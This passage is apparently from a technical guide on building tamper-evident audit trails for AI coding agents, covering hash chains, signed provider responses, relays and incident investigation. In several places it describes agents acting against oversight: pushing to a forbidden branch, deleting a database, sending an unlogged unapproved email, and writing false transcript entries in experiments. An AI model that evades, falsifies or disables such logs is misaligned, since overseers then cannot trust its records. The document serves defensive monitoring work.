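Some facts remain out of reach for one side even when the customer uses every available export.

| Matter | What the provider can know | What the customer can know |
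|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings served | Which model and settings actually ran | The model it asked for and the name in the reply |
| Reasoning | The full text | A summary, an encrypted block or nothing |
| Tools on the provider's servers | What ran and what came back | What the provider reports in the reply |
| Safety-filter results | Scores and flags | A refusal or an error, if there was one |
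| Links between accounts | Similar activity across many customers | Its own accounts only |
| Staff access to content | Who looked, when and why | A notice, if the provider offers one |
| Local commands and their effects | Only what the agent program reports back | Processes, exit codes and changed files |
| Files that the agent never sent | Nothing | Their names and contents, and often who opened them |
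| Approvals | At most a mention in a later request | Who approved an action, and when |
| Traffic to other providers | Nothing | All of it, if the capture point covers it |
| Person behind an API key | The key and a network address | The employee, job or script that used the key |

Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends saving the exact input and the tool definitions when the model's reasoning is unavailable, so that a reviewer can reconstruct the decision. These records would show whether the input contained a warning or a malicious instruction, but not why the model issued a particular command. Running the same input again may produce a different command.

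Approvals can easily go unrecorded in the provider's logs because they happen between a completion and the next request. If the agent asks to delete a folder and the command then runs, the provider may receive the same messages whether a person clicked "yes" or a setting approved the command automatically. The customer's telemetry can help tell these cases apart. For example, Anthropic documents a detailed trace for Claude Code that times the wait for permission as a separate step.

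Under Anthropic's *Access Transparency* (November 2026), some API customers receive a notice within two business days after an Anthropic employee views one of their prompts or completions. The notice gives the employee's department and a reason, but no name. It identifies the content by the completion's `id` (`msg_example2` in the invented reply), so customers can tell which request the employee read only if they saved that field. Automated scans do not produce these notices.

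### Agents that run on the provider's servers

Customers can record the least when the provider runs the agent program as well as the model. The customer sends a task, such as "fix the date test", and later receives a proposed change to the code. The agent may have made 40 requests to the model in between, but all of them stayed inside the provider's systems, so no gateway, proxy or kernel probe on the customer's network can copy them. At most, the customer can get an export of the provider's own records.

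| Product | Where the agent runs | What the customer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, for developers who build their own agents | Anthropic's servers | Session events, through the API or a web page |
| Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, when a user starts it on the web or a phone | Anthropic's servers | Transcripts through the Compliance API |
| Claude Tag, which users start by mentioning Claude in Slack | Anthropic's servers or the customer's own | Transcripts through the Compliance API |
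| Claude Code cloud sessions | Anthropic's servers | No transcripts through the Compliance API; hooks and telemetry, if the customer has set them up |
| Codex cloud tasks and code reviews | OpenAI's servers | Logs through OpenAI's Compliance API |

The Anthropic entries are as of November 2026, except the Managed Agents events, which come from the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *セッショントレーシング* ("Session tracing"). According to *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, by the monitoring company Speakeasy, Codex cloud tasks send no telemetry from the user's device, so OpenAI's feed is the only source of their token counts.

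Hosted transcripts can last a long time, but they are easy to delete. Anthropic keeps Managed Agents transcripts until the customer deletes them, and does not offer zero data retention for the product. Claude Tag transcripts disappear when someone deletes the Slack channel or removes it from Claude Tag. A routine clean-up of old channels could destroy evidence, and Anthropic advises customers to export any transcripts they need first.

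A customer can make events harder to delete, lose or rewrite by copying them off the provider's servers as they happen. Anthropic has a beta feature that sends OpenTelemetry spans to a service of the customer's choice. After delivery, that service's retention rules apply.

The customer can still log the task it sent and the result it received, and its own systems can log the agent's effects, such as a commit to a code repository or a message in Slack. Claude Tag can also run on machines the customer supplies, where the customer should be able to record commands and file changes.

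### Keys, people and relays

Provider logs also may not identify who was responsible for a request. If 30 developers share one API key, the provider sees one account and perhaps one network address. Anthropic's exports for Claude Enterprise name the user who signed in, but they exclude sessions that use an API key. To trace API requests to individual developers, the company needs its own gateway log or a separate key for each developer.

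Relays hide even more. Suppose a developer buys access from one relay, which buys it from a second, which holds the account with Anthropic. Anthropic's log shows only the second relay's account, so a search for the developer's company would find nothing. A `request-id` might identify the exchange if both relays passed it on unchanged. Even then, Anthropic might refuse to release the log because it belongs to another customer's account. If the second relay uses a stolen key, the developer's requests appear under the account the key was stolen from.

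### A record held by the software vendor

Sometimes a company that is neither the customer nor the model provider keeps the most useful record. GitLab, whose software stores and manages code, routes sessions of its GitLab Duo agents through its AI Gateway. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a feature, in beta as of October 2026, in which this gateway produces a list of events for each agent session. The owner of a top-level group can see which agent ran, in which project and when, and can open each event for details.

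GitLab can connect the agent's work to a user and a software project, which the model provider may be unable to do. However, it does not store the events by default, so an owner or security manager has to turn storage on. For some types of session, it records only details such as the time, model and tool names, without prompts or replies. A customer that runs its own copy of the AI Gateway also has to set it to forward events, or the event list stays empty.

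By default, GitLab lists a service account as the author of an agent's events and puts the person who started the session in separate fields. An auditor who searches for an employee as author would miss these sessions, but can find them with the dashboard's "Triggered by" filter.

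## Making later changes to the record detectable

By the time anyone investigates an incident, the provider may have deleted its copy of the traffic, leaving only the client-side record. Investigators then need a way to tell whether someone has edited that record. Cryptographic hashes make edits detectable if the customer regularly sends some of the hashes to an outside party.

The fingerprints mentioned in earlier sections are cryptographic hashes. SHA-256, a common choice, turns data of any length into 32 bytes, and the same data always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone can compute a SHA-256 hash, because it needs no secret key.

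### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, each hash covers one record and the hash before it:

h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) followed by record i)

The first record uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros, in place of a previous record's hash. Every program must write the record in the same byte form, including field order and spacing. RFC 8785, an internet specification, fixes these details for JSON data. The recorder can store the raw requests and replies separately and put only their hashes in the chained record.

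Suppose the agent in the date-test session runs three commands: `pytest test_dates.py`, `git push origin main` and `git status`. The second breaks the instruction never to push to the main branch. Someone later edits record 2 to show a push to a branch called `date-fix`. A checker recomputes each record's hash from its text and the previous record's stored hash. If the stored hash of record 2 begins `c07e` and the edited text gives a hash beginning `3f62`, the check fails.

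| What someone does to the log | Check of record 1 | Check of record 2 | Check of record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Edits record 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Edits record 2 and replaces its hash | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Edits record 2 and replaces hashes 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Deletes record 3 and its hash | Passes | Passes | Nothing left to check |

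Anyone who can write to the whole log can therefore change a record and rebuild the rest of the chain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a logging format for agents, estimates that converting a record to its fixed byte form and hashing it takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that speed, rebuilding a day's 10,000 records from a busy agent takes about one second.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, and it can happen by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and stores each decision in a hash chain. In five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm writes before they reached the disk, and then crashed it. Each run lost at least one decision that the service had already sent out, seven in total, yet every chain passed its checks. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chain with a list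 the test client had kept.

### Sending the latest hash to an outside party

The latest hash depends on every earlier record, so an auditor with an outside copy of it can detect a change to any record up to that point. Suppose that at 14:00 the recorder sends an auditor the number of records, 5,210, and the latest hash. At 14:40 an administrator edits a record from the morning and rebuilds the chain. The new hash of record 5,210 no longer matches the auditor's copy. If the administrator had instead cut the log back to 5,100 records, the auditor would see that 110 were missing.

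Only records written after 14:00 can change or disappear unnoticed, and the 15:00 hash will protect those too. With hourly publication, at most the last hour of records is at risk. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves the same kind of limit for an agent log with regular checkpoints, where records are exposed for at most the time between two checkpoints.

Shortening the interval adds little data. A hash and a count take about 40 bytes, so sending them every minute for a year comes to 21 MB. The auditor must also notice when an expected hash doesn't arrive. Otherwise someone could stop the messages and then rewrite everything recorded since the last one.

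A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and send one version's hash to the auditor and the other's to a customer. The two recipients can catch this by comparing hashes. *NovaFabric* (2026) instead has independent witnesses sign each checkpoint of its agent log before anyone accepts it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a similar system for CloudTrail, its log of activity in customers' cloud accounts. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail uses SHA-256 hashes and digital signatures to show whether anyone has modified or deleted a log file after delivery. The checking tool starts with the newest signed digest, a file that lists the hashes of log files, and works backwards. If a digest is missing, the tool reports the period it could not check. A company's own checker should do the same, because investigators need to know which hours are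 in doubt.

### Proving that one record belongs to the log

A company may need to show an outsider one disputed record without revealing the rest. With a hash chain alone, it would have to hand over every record from that one to the next published hash. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, avoids this.

In a log of four records, the recorder hashes each record to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single value called the root, which it publishes. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the company gives the checker record 3, D and AB. The checker computes C from the record, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD. If the result matches the published root, record 3 is in the log.

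This set of hashes is called an inclusion proof. It grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so the proof for a log of a million records contains about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 640 bytes. The proof reveals nothing readable about the other records.

A consistency proof compares two published roots. It can show that the 15:00 log contains the whole 14:00 log, unchanged and in the same order, with new records only at the end. *Right to History* (2026) explains that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, relies on both kinds of proof.

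Neither proof shows that the recorder captured everything, because the tree is still valid if one of the agent's model calls never reached the log.

### Timestamps, storage and keys

The recorder's clock may be wrong, or someone may have set it back. A trusted timestamp gives outside evidence of the time. The recorder sends a hash of the record to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The authority never sees the record. RFC 3161 defines the format.

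The timestamp proves that the record existed by the time shown, but not when the event happened or that it happened at all, since an operator can get a genuine timestamp for an invented record. For European companies, the choice of authority can matter in court because EU law presumes that data with a "qualified" timestamp from an approved provider is unchanged. *Mandato* (2026) describes a plan to use qualified timestamps for this reason.

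Sharif estimates that each timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. For 10,000 records a day, that adds up to 8 to 33 minutes of waiting. Timestamping only the latest hash each hour takes 24 requests a day and covers all the records.

Hashes can reveal damage to a record but cannot undo it, whereas write-once storage can prevent the damage by blocking changes and deletions until a set date. Sharif recommends keeping one copy in a searchable database for daily work and another in an append-only store run by someone other than the agent's operator, and comparing the two hourly or daily. The company should choose the retention period carefully, because write-once storage also blocks deletions that privacy law may require. The store can protect only the records it receives, so the recorder should send each one immediately instead of holding a day's worth on the developer's machine.

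Signatures show which key signed a record, so their value depends on who can use the key. An agent that can use it can sign false records. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another proposed format, the platform that runs the log signs the records, and the agent never has the key. A company can also keep the key in a separate device or service that signs hashes but never releases the key. Even then, whoever controls the signing service can rebuild the log and sign it again, so the company still needs to publish its hashes.

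Some logs use a shared secret key instead of a signature. This is a poor choice for outside audits, because anyone who has the key needed to check the log can also forge it.

The agent must have no write access to the log. The recorder should run on another machine or under an account the agent cannot use, and the log server should accept new records but reject edits. The agent also shouldn't be able to stop the recorder or change its settings. A company can test this by telling an agent to alter and delete a log entry, then checking that both attempts fail.

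The agent still influences what the log contains, because the recorder copies its traffic. A tool's output might include lines that look like log entries. The recorder must store this output as text inside a field, so that programs don't parse it as separate records.

### Unchanged, complete and true

Hashes can help an auditor check whether the log has changed since it was written, but not whether it is complete or whether its records were true when written.

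| Problem | Chain that its owner keeps private | Chain with its hash and count published hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old record | Detected | Detected |
| The owner edits an old record and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Detected, if the record is older than the last publication |
| The newest records disappear | Missed | Detected, except those written since the last publication |
| The recorder never writes an exchange | Missed | Missed |
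| The recorder writes something false | Missed | Missed |

Zhao and colleagues prove that hashes and signatures cannot show that a log is complete. For example, an agent might send three approved emails and log all of them, or it might also send a fourth, unapproved email without logging it. The log, its signatures and its published hashes would be identical in both cases, so no check of the log alone can confirm that a person approved every email.

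Numbering the records in sequence helps a little. If record 212 follows record 210, record 211 is missing. But whoever deletes record 211 may be able to renumber the rest, and exchanges the recorder doesn't capture leave no gap in the numbering. Counts from other systems, such as the mail server's count of emails sent or the number of requests on the provider's bill, are stronger evidence.

A system can also block an action until it has saved the record. Shaw's service saves each decision before it answers, and returns an error if the save fails. Shaw tested this over 70 runs with 13 kinds of failure, including crashes, network cuts and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that a client had received.

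The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline, so a recorded permission doesn't prove that the action took place. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On a laptop, one customer's log handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became too long. That seems enough for most companies. If 1,000 developers' agents each make 400 model requests in an eight-hour day, together they average about 14 requests a second, although peaks will be higher.

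A gateway could apply this method to streamed replies by passing on text immediately but holding back the event that completes a tool call until it has saved the call. The agent program needs the complete call to run the command, so the record would exist before the command runs.

Checking that a record is true is harder than checking that it hasn't changed. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the transcripts of aider, a coding agent. They then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed its checks in all 28 runs, because the false records had not changed since aider wrote them.

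Careful reading is also an unreliable way to detect changes. In another test, Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 transcripts and showed people the altered and original copies separately. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Comparing transcripts with a separate log of traffic and processes worked far better, catching 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs with no false alarms on 84 unaltered transcripts. A provider's signature could add evidence that a completion is genuine.

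### Halo-record

Halo-record is a free, open-source tool that keeps a hash chain of an agent's actions, including tool calls, model calls, data access and human approvals. Brian Kuan wrote it for companies that sell agents and need to show customers what those agents did with their data. A developer can add it to a Python program with one line of code. It can also import records from gateways and OpenTelemetry, and labels each record with its source.

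The tool stores hashes and short, redacted summaries of tool inputs, not the raw inputs. This protects privacy, but investigators cannot recover an exact command from a hash. They can only check whether a command they already have matches it. A company that wants to reconstruct incidents therefore needs to keep the raw traffic elsewhere.

A vendor can edit its records and rebuild the hash chain without detection unless someone else holds the hashes. The project's page, *halo-record*, acknowledges that a vendor can delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain. But it also advertises "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit" and claims that a chain held only by the vendor proves that nobody edited the records. When a reader of Kuan's launch post, *Show HN*, asked what would stop a vendor from rebuilding the chain, Kuan's answer was to publish checkpoints on a schedule.

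Halo-record can send the record count and latest hash to an outside "witness". Anyone can run a witness, but a customer has little reason to trust one run by the vendor. The tool usually runs inside the agent's own program, so a faulty or deceptive program can bypass it, and the witness would confirm only the records that the program writes. Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness service. According to *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), the tool's users in August 2026 were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

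### The Sharif draft

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* proposes a common format for agent logs. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Its August 2026 version requires 12 fields in each record, including the time, agent, session, type of action, outcome and hash of the previous record. It defines seven types of action, such as calling a tool, making a decision and handing a task to another agent.

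Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so the newest record is unprotected until the next one arrives. The last record of a session stays unprotected unless the recorder signs it or publishes its hash. The draft also bans raw inputs and outputs from the log, so a company must keep them in a separate system if it wants to read them later.

The draft's main addition to an ordinary hash chain is a field that shows whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. If an agent's request to send money is refused, a record written in advance is evidence that a control blocked it. The draft requires advance records for refusals and for decisions passed to a person. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires them before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message.

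However, the recorder fills in this field itself and could label a late record as an early one. An outside timestamp can expose this. If the permission's outside timestamp is earlier than the mail server's delivery time, the permission existed before the email went out. If the timestamp is later, no outside evidence shows that the permission was recorded first.

The draft also distinguishes self-recording, in which the agent writes its own log, from independent recording by a gateway or another separate component. It allows self-recording for agents with little or no verified identity and recommends independent recording for the rest. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave things out, but a company that runs both the agent and the gateway may have one even if the software does not.

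Sharif's draft is not a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists six other proposals for similar records. The IETF discussed forming a group on agent auditing at its November 2026 meeting, but the agenda excluded presentations of specific solutions, and Shaw reports that no working group existed yet. Sharif's draft is also changing quickly. By November it had reached its twelfth version, which added signed statements that a log is complete, though a statement signed by the log's owner is still only the owner's claim.

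The August version also gives an outdated start date for the EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems. It gives August 2026, but Zhao and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A company can use the draft as a checklist of fields now, but should keep its original records so it can convert them when a standard appears.

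## Proving that the provider sent what was recorded

A record can match every published hash and still contain a completion that the customer made up. Suppose the date-test agent pushes broken code to the main branch at 14:10, and the company blames the model. It produces a record in which a completion contains the command `git push origin main`, and the record's hash matches the one an auditor received at 15:00. The match rules out only a forgery made after 15:00, so the provider can answer that the company, which controls the recorder, could have written the completion itself before sending the hash.

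In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks how to prove to strangers that a text came from OpenAI. Strangers can't look up the response's identifier without access to the customer's project, and the customer could have faked the returned data, a screenshot or a hash.

While the provider still has its copy of the completion, an auditor can avoid relying on the customer by fetching it directly with a temporary key for the customer's project. If the customer fetches the copy and passes on the file, the auditor still has to trust the customer. Once the provider's copy expires, the customer needs to have collected proof when the completion arrived.

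### Why a saved TLS session is not proof

Saving the encrypted traffic along with its keys is not enough to prove what the provider sent, because TLS guarantees who sent what only to the two machines in the connection.

When the connection opens, the provider's server signs part of the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. Nobody else can make that signature, so a saved copy is good evidence that the customer connected to the provider. TLS protects the data itself with secret keys that both machines share. Each piece of data carries a short code, called a tag, computed with one of those keys.

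The customer's machine can trust a correct tag because only it and the machine at the other end of the connection have the keys to make one, and it didn't make the tag itself. An outsider cannot rule out that the customer made it. The customer could use the same keys to encrypt an invented completion, compute a correct tag and save the result after the genuine opening exchange.

### Signed responses

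The provider can digitally sign a response with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The customer can therefore verify a signed response but cannot forge one.

Liu and colleagues proposed such a signature in April 2026, in the same study that measured malicious relays. It would cover the model's name, the tool's name, the tool's arguments, the finish reason and a number chosen by the customer, according to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026). The agent program would send a new random number with each request and check the signature before running the tool call. If a relay changed `git status` to another command, the check would fail, and the random number would stop the relay from reusing an old signed call.

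This signature does not cover the request, which limits its value as evidence in a dispute. A customer could ask the model to produce `git push origin main`, then present the signed call as the answer to an innocent question. The signature also does not cover ordinary text, so it cannot settle an argument about what the model told someone.

The sign-c design in *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the request in what the provider's side signs. One signature covers the session, the turn, a hash of the request, and a hash of the tool calls with the finish reason. The provider's side first puts the tool calls into a standard form, because honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing. In tests on a popular open-source relay, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. But the signature does not cover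 ordinary text or the model's name, so it would not help a customer who disputes which model answered.

A relay could also remove the signature. To guard against this, the customer's software must be configured in advance to require the provider's signature and treat a missing one as a failure. It also needs a public key that the relay could not have replaced. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching the key directly from the provider's website or including it in the software. If the record may matter years later, the customer should also save the public key with a trusted timestamp, since the provider may retire the key.

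No major provider appears to have adopted response signing since Liu and colleagues proposed it. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), an August proposal submitted to the IETF, still described the origin of model replies as "verified by no one". Crosley's October revision treats provider signatures as still missing. In Anthropic's current documentation, the example replies have a `signature` on reasoning blocks but none on text or tool calls.

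Key management may be an obstacle, though speed is not. One participant in the OpenAI thread objects that thousands of servers, some run by other companies, would need access to the signing key. The customer answers that a separate, tightly guarded service could sign the replies afterwards. The participant who raised the objection also asks how signing would make OpenAI more money. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, likewise argues that a workable defence must suit the incentives of users, relays and providers.

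Some smaller services do sign. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* explains that its EigenAI service signs every response over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. However, it joins these parts without separators. In the documentation's own example, the prompt messages "Hello" and "World" and the reply "AI response here" become one string:

`1gpt-oss-120b-f16HelloWorldAI response here`

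A customer could claim that the prompt was only "Hello" and that the reply began with "World". The signed string would be the same, so the signature would still pass. The customer could therefore pass off the end of its own prompt as the start of the model's reply. A signature scheme for evidence should mark where each part begins and ends, or hash the parts separately.

Even a well-designed signature doesn't prove which model produced an output. A provider could run a cheaper model, put the expensive model's name in the reply and sign it. meawoppl (2026), a blogger who urges the major providers to sign, therefore goes too far in writing that a signed output proves that a specific model produced it.

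### AEX

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a fuller scheme that links a whole request to a whole reply. The customer adds an `attestation` field to its request, and the service returns a signed object in a field of the same name. If the customer marks the signature as required, a service that cannot provide one should return an error.

The signed object contains a request commitment, which is a hash of the request in a fixed form together with an optional random number. Without the random number, someone who sees the hash of a short request could guess the text and check the guess.

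The customer chooses how much of the request the commitment covers:

- all of it
- everything except certain named fields
- only certain named fields, along with a list of any that were absent

Listing the absent fields lets the customer detect an intermediary that adds tools to a request that had none. But because the customer chooses which fields the commitment covers, an outsider should check that choice. A commitment that covers only the `model` field would let the customer swap in a different conversation later.

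For a reply that arrives in one piece, the output commitment is a hash of the whole reply. For a streamed reply, AEX builds a hash chain over the chunks. H_i and chain_0 also include fixed labels, left out here, so that nobody can pass off one kind of hash as another:

H_i = SHA-256(i followed by chunk i)

chain_0 = SHA-256(r followed by e)

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) followed by H_i)

Here r is the request commitment, and e is the commitment to the request after any permitted rewriting. If nobody rewrote the request, e equals r. The last value in the chain is the output commitment, and the service signs it with the final chunk.

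The tool call that reads `dates.py` arrives in three chunks, which are `{"path": "da`, `tes.py"}` and a chunk with the stop reason. If a relay changes the second chunk to `ta.py"}`, the agent reads `data.py` instead. H_2 changes, so chain_2 and chain_3 change too, and the result no longer matches the signed value. If the relay drops the third chunk, the final signature is missing and the customer's software reports a cut-off reply. The chain starts from the request, so the customer also cannot attach the signed reply to a different request.

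Merging the first two chunks breaks the chain even though the text stays the same. The assembled reply is therefore not enough to repeat the check, so a recorder must save every chunk separately.

The provider can also sign checkpoints partway through a stream. If the connection later fails, the customer can still prove what arrived before the last checkpoint, such as words that a developer saw on screen.

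Many gateways change traffic for good reasons, such as removing personal data. AEX handles this with signed receipts that name the intermediary and give the commitment before and after its change. For a rewritten reply, the provider signs the original output, each intermediary signs its own step, and the last one signs the version that the customer receives. A checker can follow this chain without seeing the hidden versions. Once an intermediary rewrites the stream, checkpoints are not possible, so the agent program cannot verify anything until the reply ends.

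A receipt shows who changed the text, but not whether the change was reasonable. If the company's own gateway signs a receipt for "removing personal data", an outsider must trust the company that nothing else was removed. The company should therefore keep the original output, which the outsider can check against the provider's signature. Without a signature from the provider, a final signature from the company's gateway would not solve the forgery problem.

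Guan states that a valid AEX signature does not prove that a reply is true, rule out hidden prompts, or show which model weights or hardware the provider used. A dishonest signer can sign false statements, so the checker must decide which signers to trust.

AEX is still a prototype. Guan tested it on one computer with a simulated provider, and all 60 automated tests passed. For five kinds of successful exchange, each run 20 times, the median time to check a reply was about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. These tests show that the software can follow the scheme, but not that different companies' systems would work together.

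### TLS notarisation

A customer can avoid depending on the provider by bringing a third party, the notary, into the TLS connection. The open-source project TLSNotary and the academic protocol DECO both do this. The provider sees an ordinary connection and does not have to change anything.

The notary and the customer's machine jointly play the client's part in TLS:

1. Each holds a share of the session keys, and neither has the whole set.
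2. They encrypt the request together, using a technique called secure multi-party computation, which lets two machines calculate a result without showing each other their inputs.
3. When the encrypted reply arrives, the customer commits to it, for example with a hash, before it has the full keys. It therefore cannot make a correct tag for an invented reply.
4. The notary signs a statement that names the server and includes the commitment.

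The notary never reads the conversation. The customer can later reveal parts of it and hide others, such as its API key. An outsider must trust that the notary and the customer did not collude, so a subsidiary of the customer would be a poor notary. The customer must arrange the notarisation beforehand, because nobody can notarise a session that has already ended. If the traffic goes through a relay, the notary's statement proves only what the relay sent.

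Cost is the main problem for agents. The TLSNotary project's FAQ projected, for a version planned for 2025, that the customer would upload about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte sent and 40 KB for each kilobyte received. Replies are therefore cheap and requests expensive, which suits a short web query much better than an agent that resends its history every turn. For the 80 KB request that Claude Code sent with a one-sentence question, and a 20 KB reply, the upload would be:

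25 MB + 80 × 10 MB + 20 × 0.04 MB ≈ 826 MB

On a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, this takes more than a minute. The 40-turn session in the storage example, with 12.6 MB of requests, would need about 126 GB. Newer versions may do better, so a customer should measure the current one. Even with a tenfold improvement, notarisation would use too much data and time for everyday coding sessions, though it could suit a few short test prompts.

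DECO also has a more efficient mode, in which the notary forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. Once the notary has a copy of the encrypted reply, the customer can have the full keys, because it can no longer change that copy. This works only if the customer cannot interfere with the network between the notary and the provider.

### Attested relays

A customer that uses a relay may want assurance that the relay cannot alter replies. Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, which runs the relay's text-handling part inside a hardware enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read or change.

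The hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the code loaded into the enclave and signs it. The relay's operator publishes the source code, and the customer reviews it, builds it and notes the measurement. At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's machine sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a signed document with its measurement, the random number and a hash of its TLS certificate. The customer's program sends nothing else until all three match. The enclave then passes the request to one of a few provider addresses fixed in its code and returns the reply, changing neither.

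The operator still chooses the provider account and handles billing, but the software for those tasks stays outside the enclave. The code the customer must trust is 851 lines long, short enough to review. In a small test, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in that code. OpenAI's Codex found eight of them, and Claude Code found all ten.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, and an ordinary relay running the same code accounted for 3.7 of those. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request, and opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with a model call, which took about a second in the same tests.

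AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest. It protects the reply on its way from the provider to the customer but cannot show that the provider ran the right model. Xie and colleagues also leave out physical attacks on the hardware. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages.

After the session ends, the customer could still forge a record of it, because the customer shares TLS keys with the enclave just as it would with the provider. Its saved copy therefore can't prove to an outsider what was sent. Xie and colleagues note that a later version could add signed receipts.

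Phala, which runs an attested gateway for AI models, already issues such receipts. The gateway signs hashes of the exact request and response, including the layout of a streamed reply. An outsider can check the receipt against the customer's saved bytes, then check the evidence that a genuine enclave holds the signing key. To show that known code handled the exchange, the outsider also needs an independent list of approved versions. Phala warns that ordinary web clients do not perform these checks, and that evidence about the model service behind the gateway varies by provider.

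A company could use the same approach for its own gateway, with an enclave that connects to the provider, records the reply and signs it. The company's administrators could not forge this evidence, and the provider would not have to help produce it. Outsiders would have to trust the hardware maker and the gateway's code, but not the company. This looks more practical than TLS notarisation for long agent sessions.

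### Signatures on reasoning blocks

Customers cannot use the `signature` on Anthropic's reasoning blocks to prove that the provider sent what was recorded. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the field lets the interface verify, when a customer sends a block back, that Claude generated it. Google's *Thought signatures* describes similar encrypted fields for Gemini models and says that customers must return these fields exactly as they received them.

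In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reports that Anthropic's field appears to contain no digital signature. It looks like encrypted data with a built-in check against changes. Only the provider has the key, so there is no public key that anyone else could use to test it.

An auditor could send a block back to see whether the provider accepts it, but in May 2026 acceptance showed little about where the block originally appeared. Green found that both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted unmodified blocks moved between sessions and between accounts. In one test, a GPT-5.5 session repeated a number that appeared only in a block from another account. A customer could therefore have placed a genuine block beside an invented tool call.

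Anthropic has since added a check on the history before a block, so acceptance is now better evidence about the request that led to the block. But as Anthropic describes it, the check does not cover the tool call that followed the block, which is usually the disputed part.

On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. If an auditor sends the block from an unrelated account, Anthropic's interface drops it and continues without an error. The auditor would therefore need access to the customer's account and would have to look for signs that the model had received the block.

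A rejected block does not prove tampering either. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes a January incident in which genuine blocks from one cloud platform were rejected on another.

### What each method proves, and who must cooperate

| Method | What an outsider can conclude | Whose cooperation it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash published on time | The record existed by then | Someone outside the company to hold the hash | Whether the completion is genuine |
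| Saved TLS session and keys | At most, that the customer connected to the provider | Nobody's | What the provider sent |
| Auditor fetches the provider's copy | The record matches what the provider stored | The provider, while it has the copy; the customer, for access | Whether the provider's copy is honest |
| Signature proposed by Liu and colleagues | The provider issued this tool call under this model name | The provider | The request; ordinary text; the model that really ran |
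| sign-c | The provider issued these tool calls in answer to this request | The provider | Ordinary text; the model |
| AEX, signed by the provider | The provider linked this request, or the parts covered, to this whole reply | The provider, and any gateway that rewrites traffic | Hidden prompts; the model that really ran |
| TLS notarisation | The named server sent this reply | An independent notary | Collusion with the notary; the model that really ran |
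| AEGIS | Nothing after the session; during it, the customer knows that the relay changed nothing | The relay's operator and the hardware maker | The provider's honesty |
| Attested gateway with receipts | Approved code received this request and returned this reply | The gateway's operator and the hardware maker | Often, what happened beyond the gateway |
| Signature on a reasoning block | Very little without the provider's help; the provider can recognise its own block | The provider, and the customer for account access | The text and tool calls after the block |

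## Investigating an incident with both records

No major provider appears to sign its replies, so investigators usually have to compare the customer's copy of the traffic with the provider's copy and with the logs of the systems the agent acted on. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), combining several logs may also help explain how an agent and its subagents affected one another.

In an invented example, a ticket seller's database server is running out of space, and a developer asks a coding agent to free some up. A few minutes later the company's website fails because its customer database is gone. The agent's traffic went through the company's gateway, which logs every request and reply. The developer had signed in with a business account, so the provider's export covers the session too.

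### Preserving the evidence

The company should revoke the agent's passwords and keys at once, but it should not wipe the laptop or reinstall the agent program. Investigators then copy everything that could expire or change:

- the gateway log, with raw requests and replies
- the transcripts, including those of subagents
- the agent program's version, settings and memory files
- the process log from the laptop and the logs of the database server
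- the files and web pages that the agent read, as they stood at the time

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, collected the views of 23 experts on what reports of attacks on agents should record. They stress recording the agent's context, all the text in the model's input, because manipulated text may exist only briefly and leave no trace elsewhere. They also recommend recording which identity the agent used for each tool call, since an agent may act with a developer's permissions or with its own.

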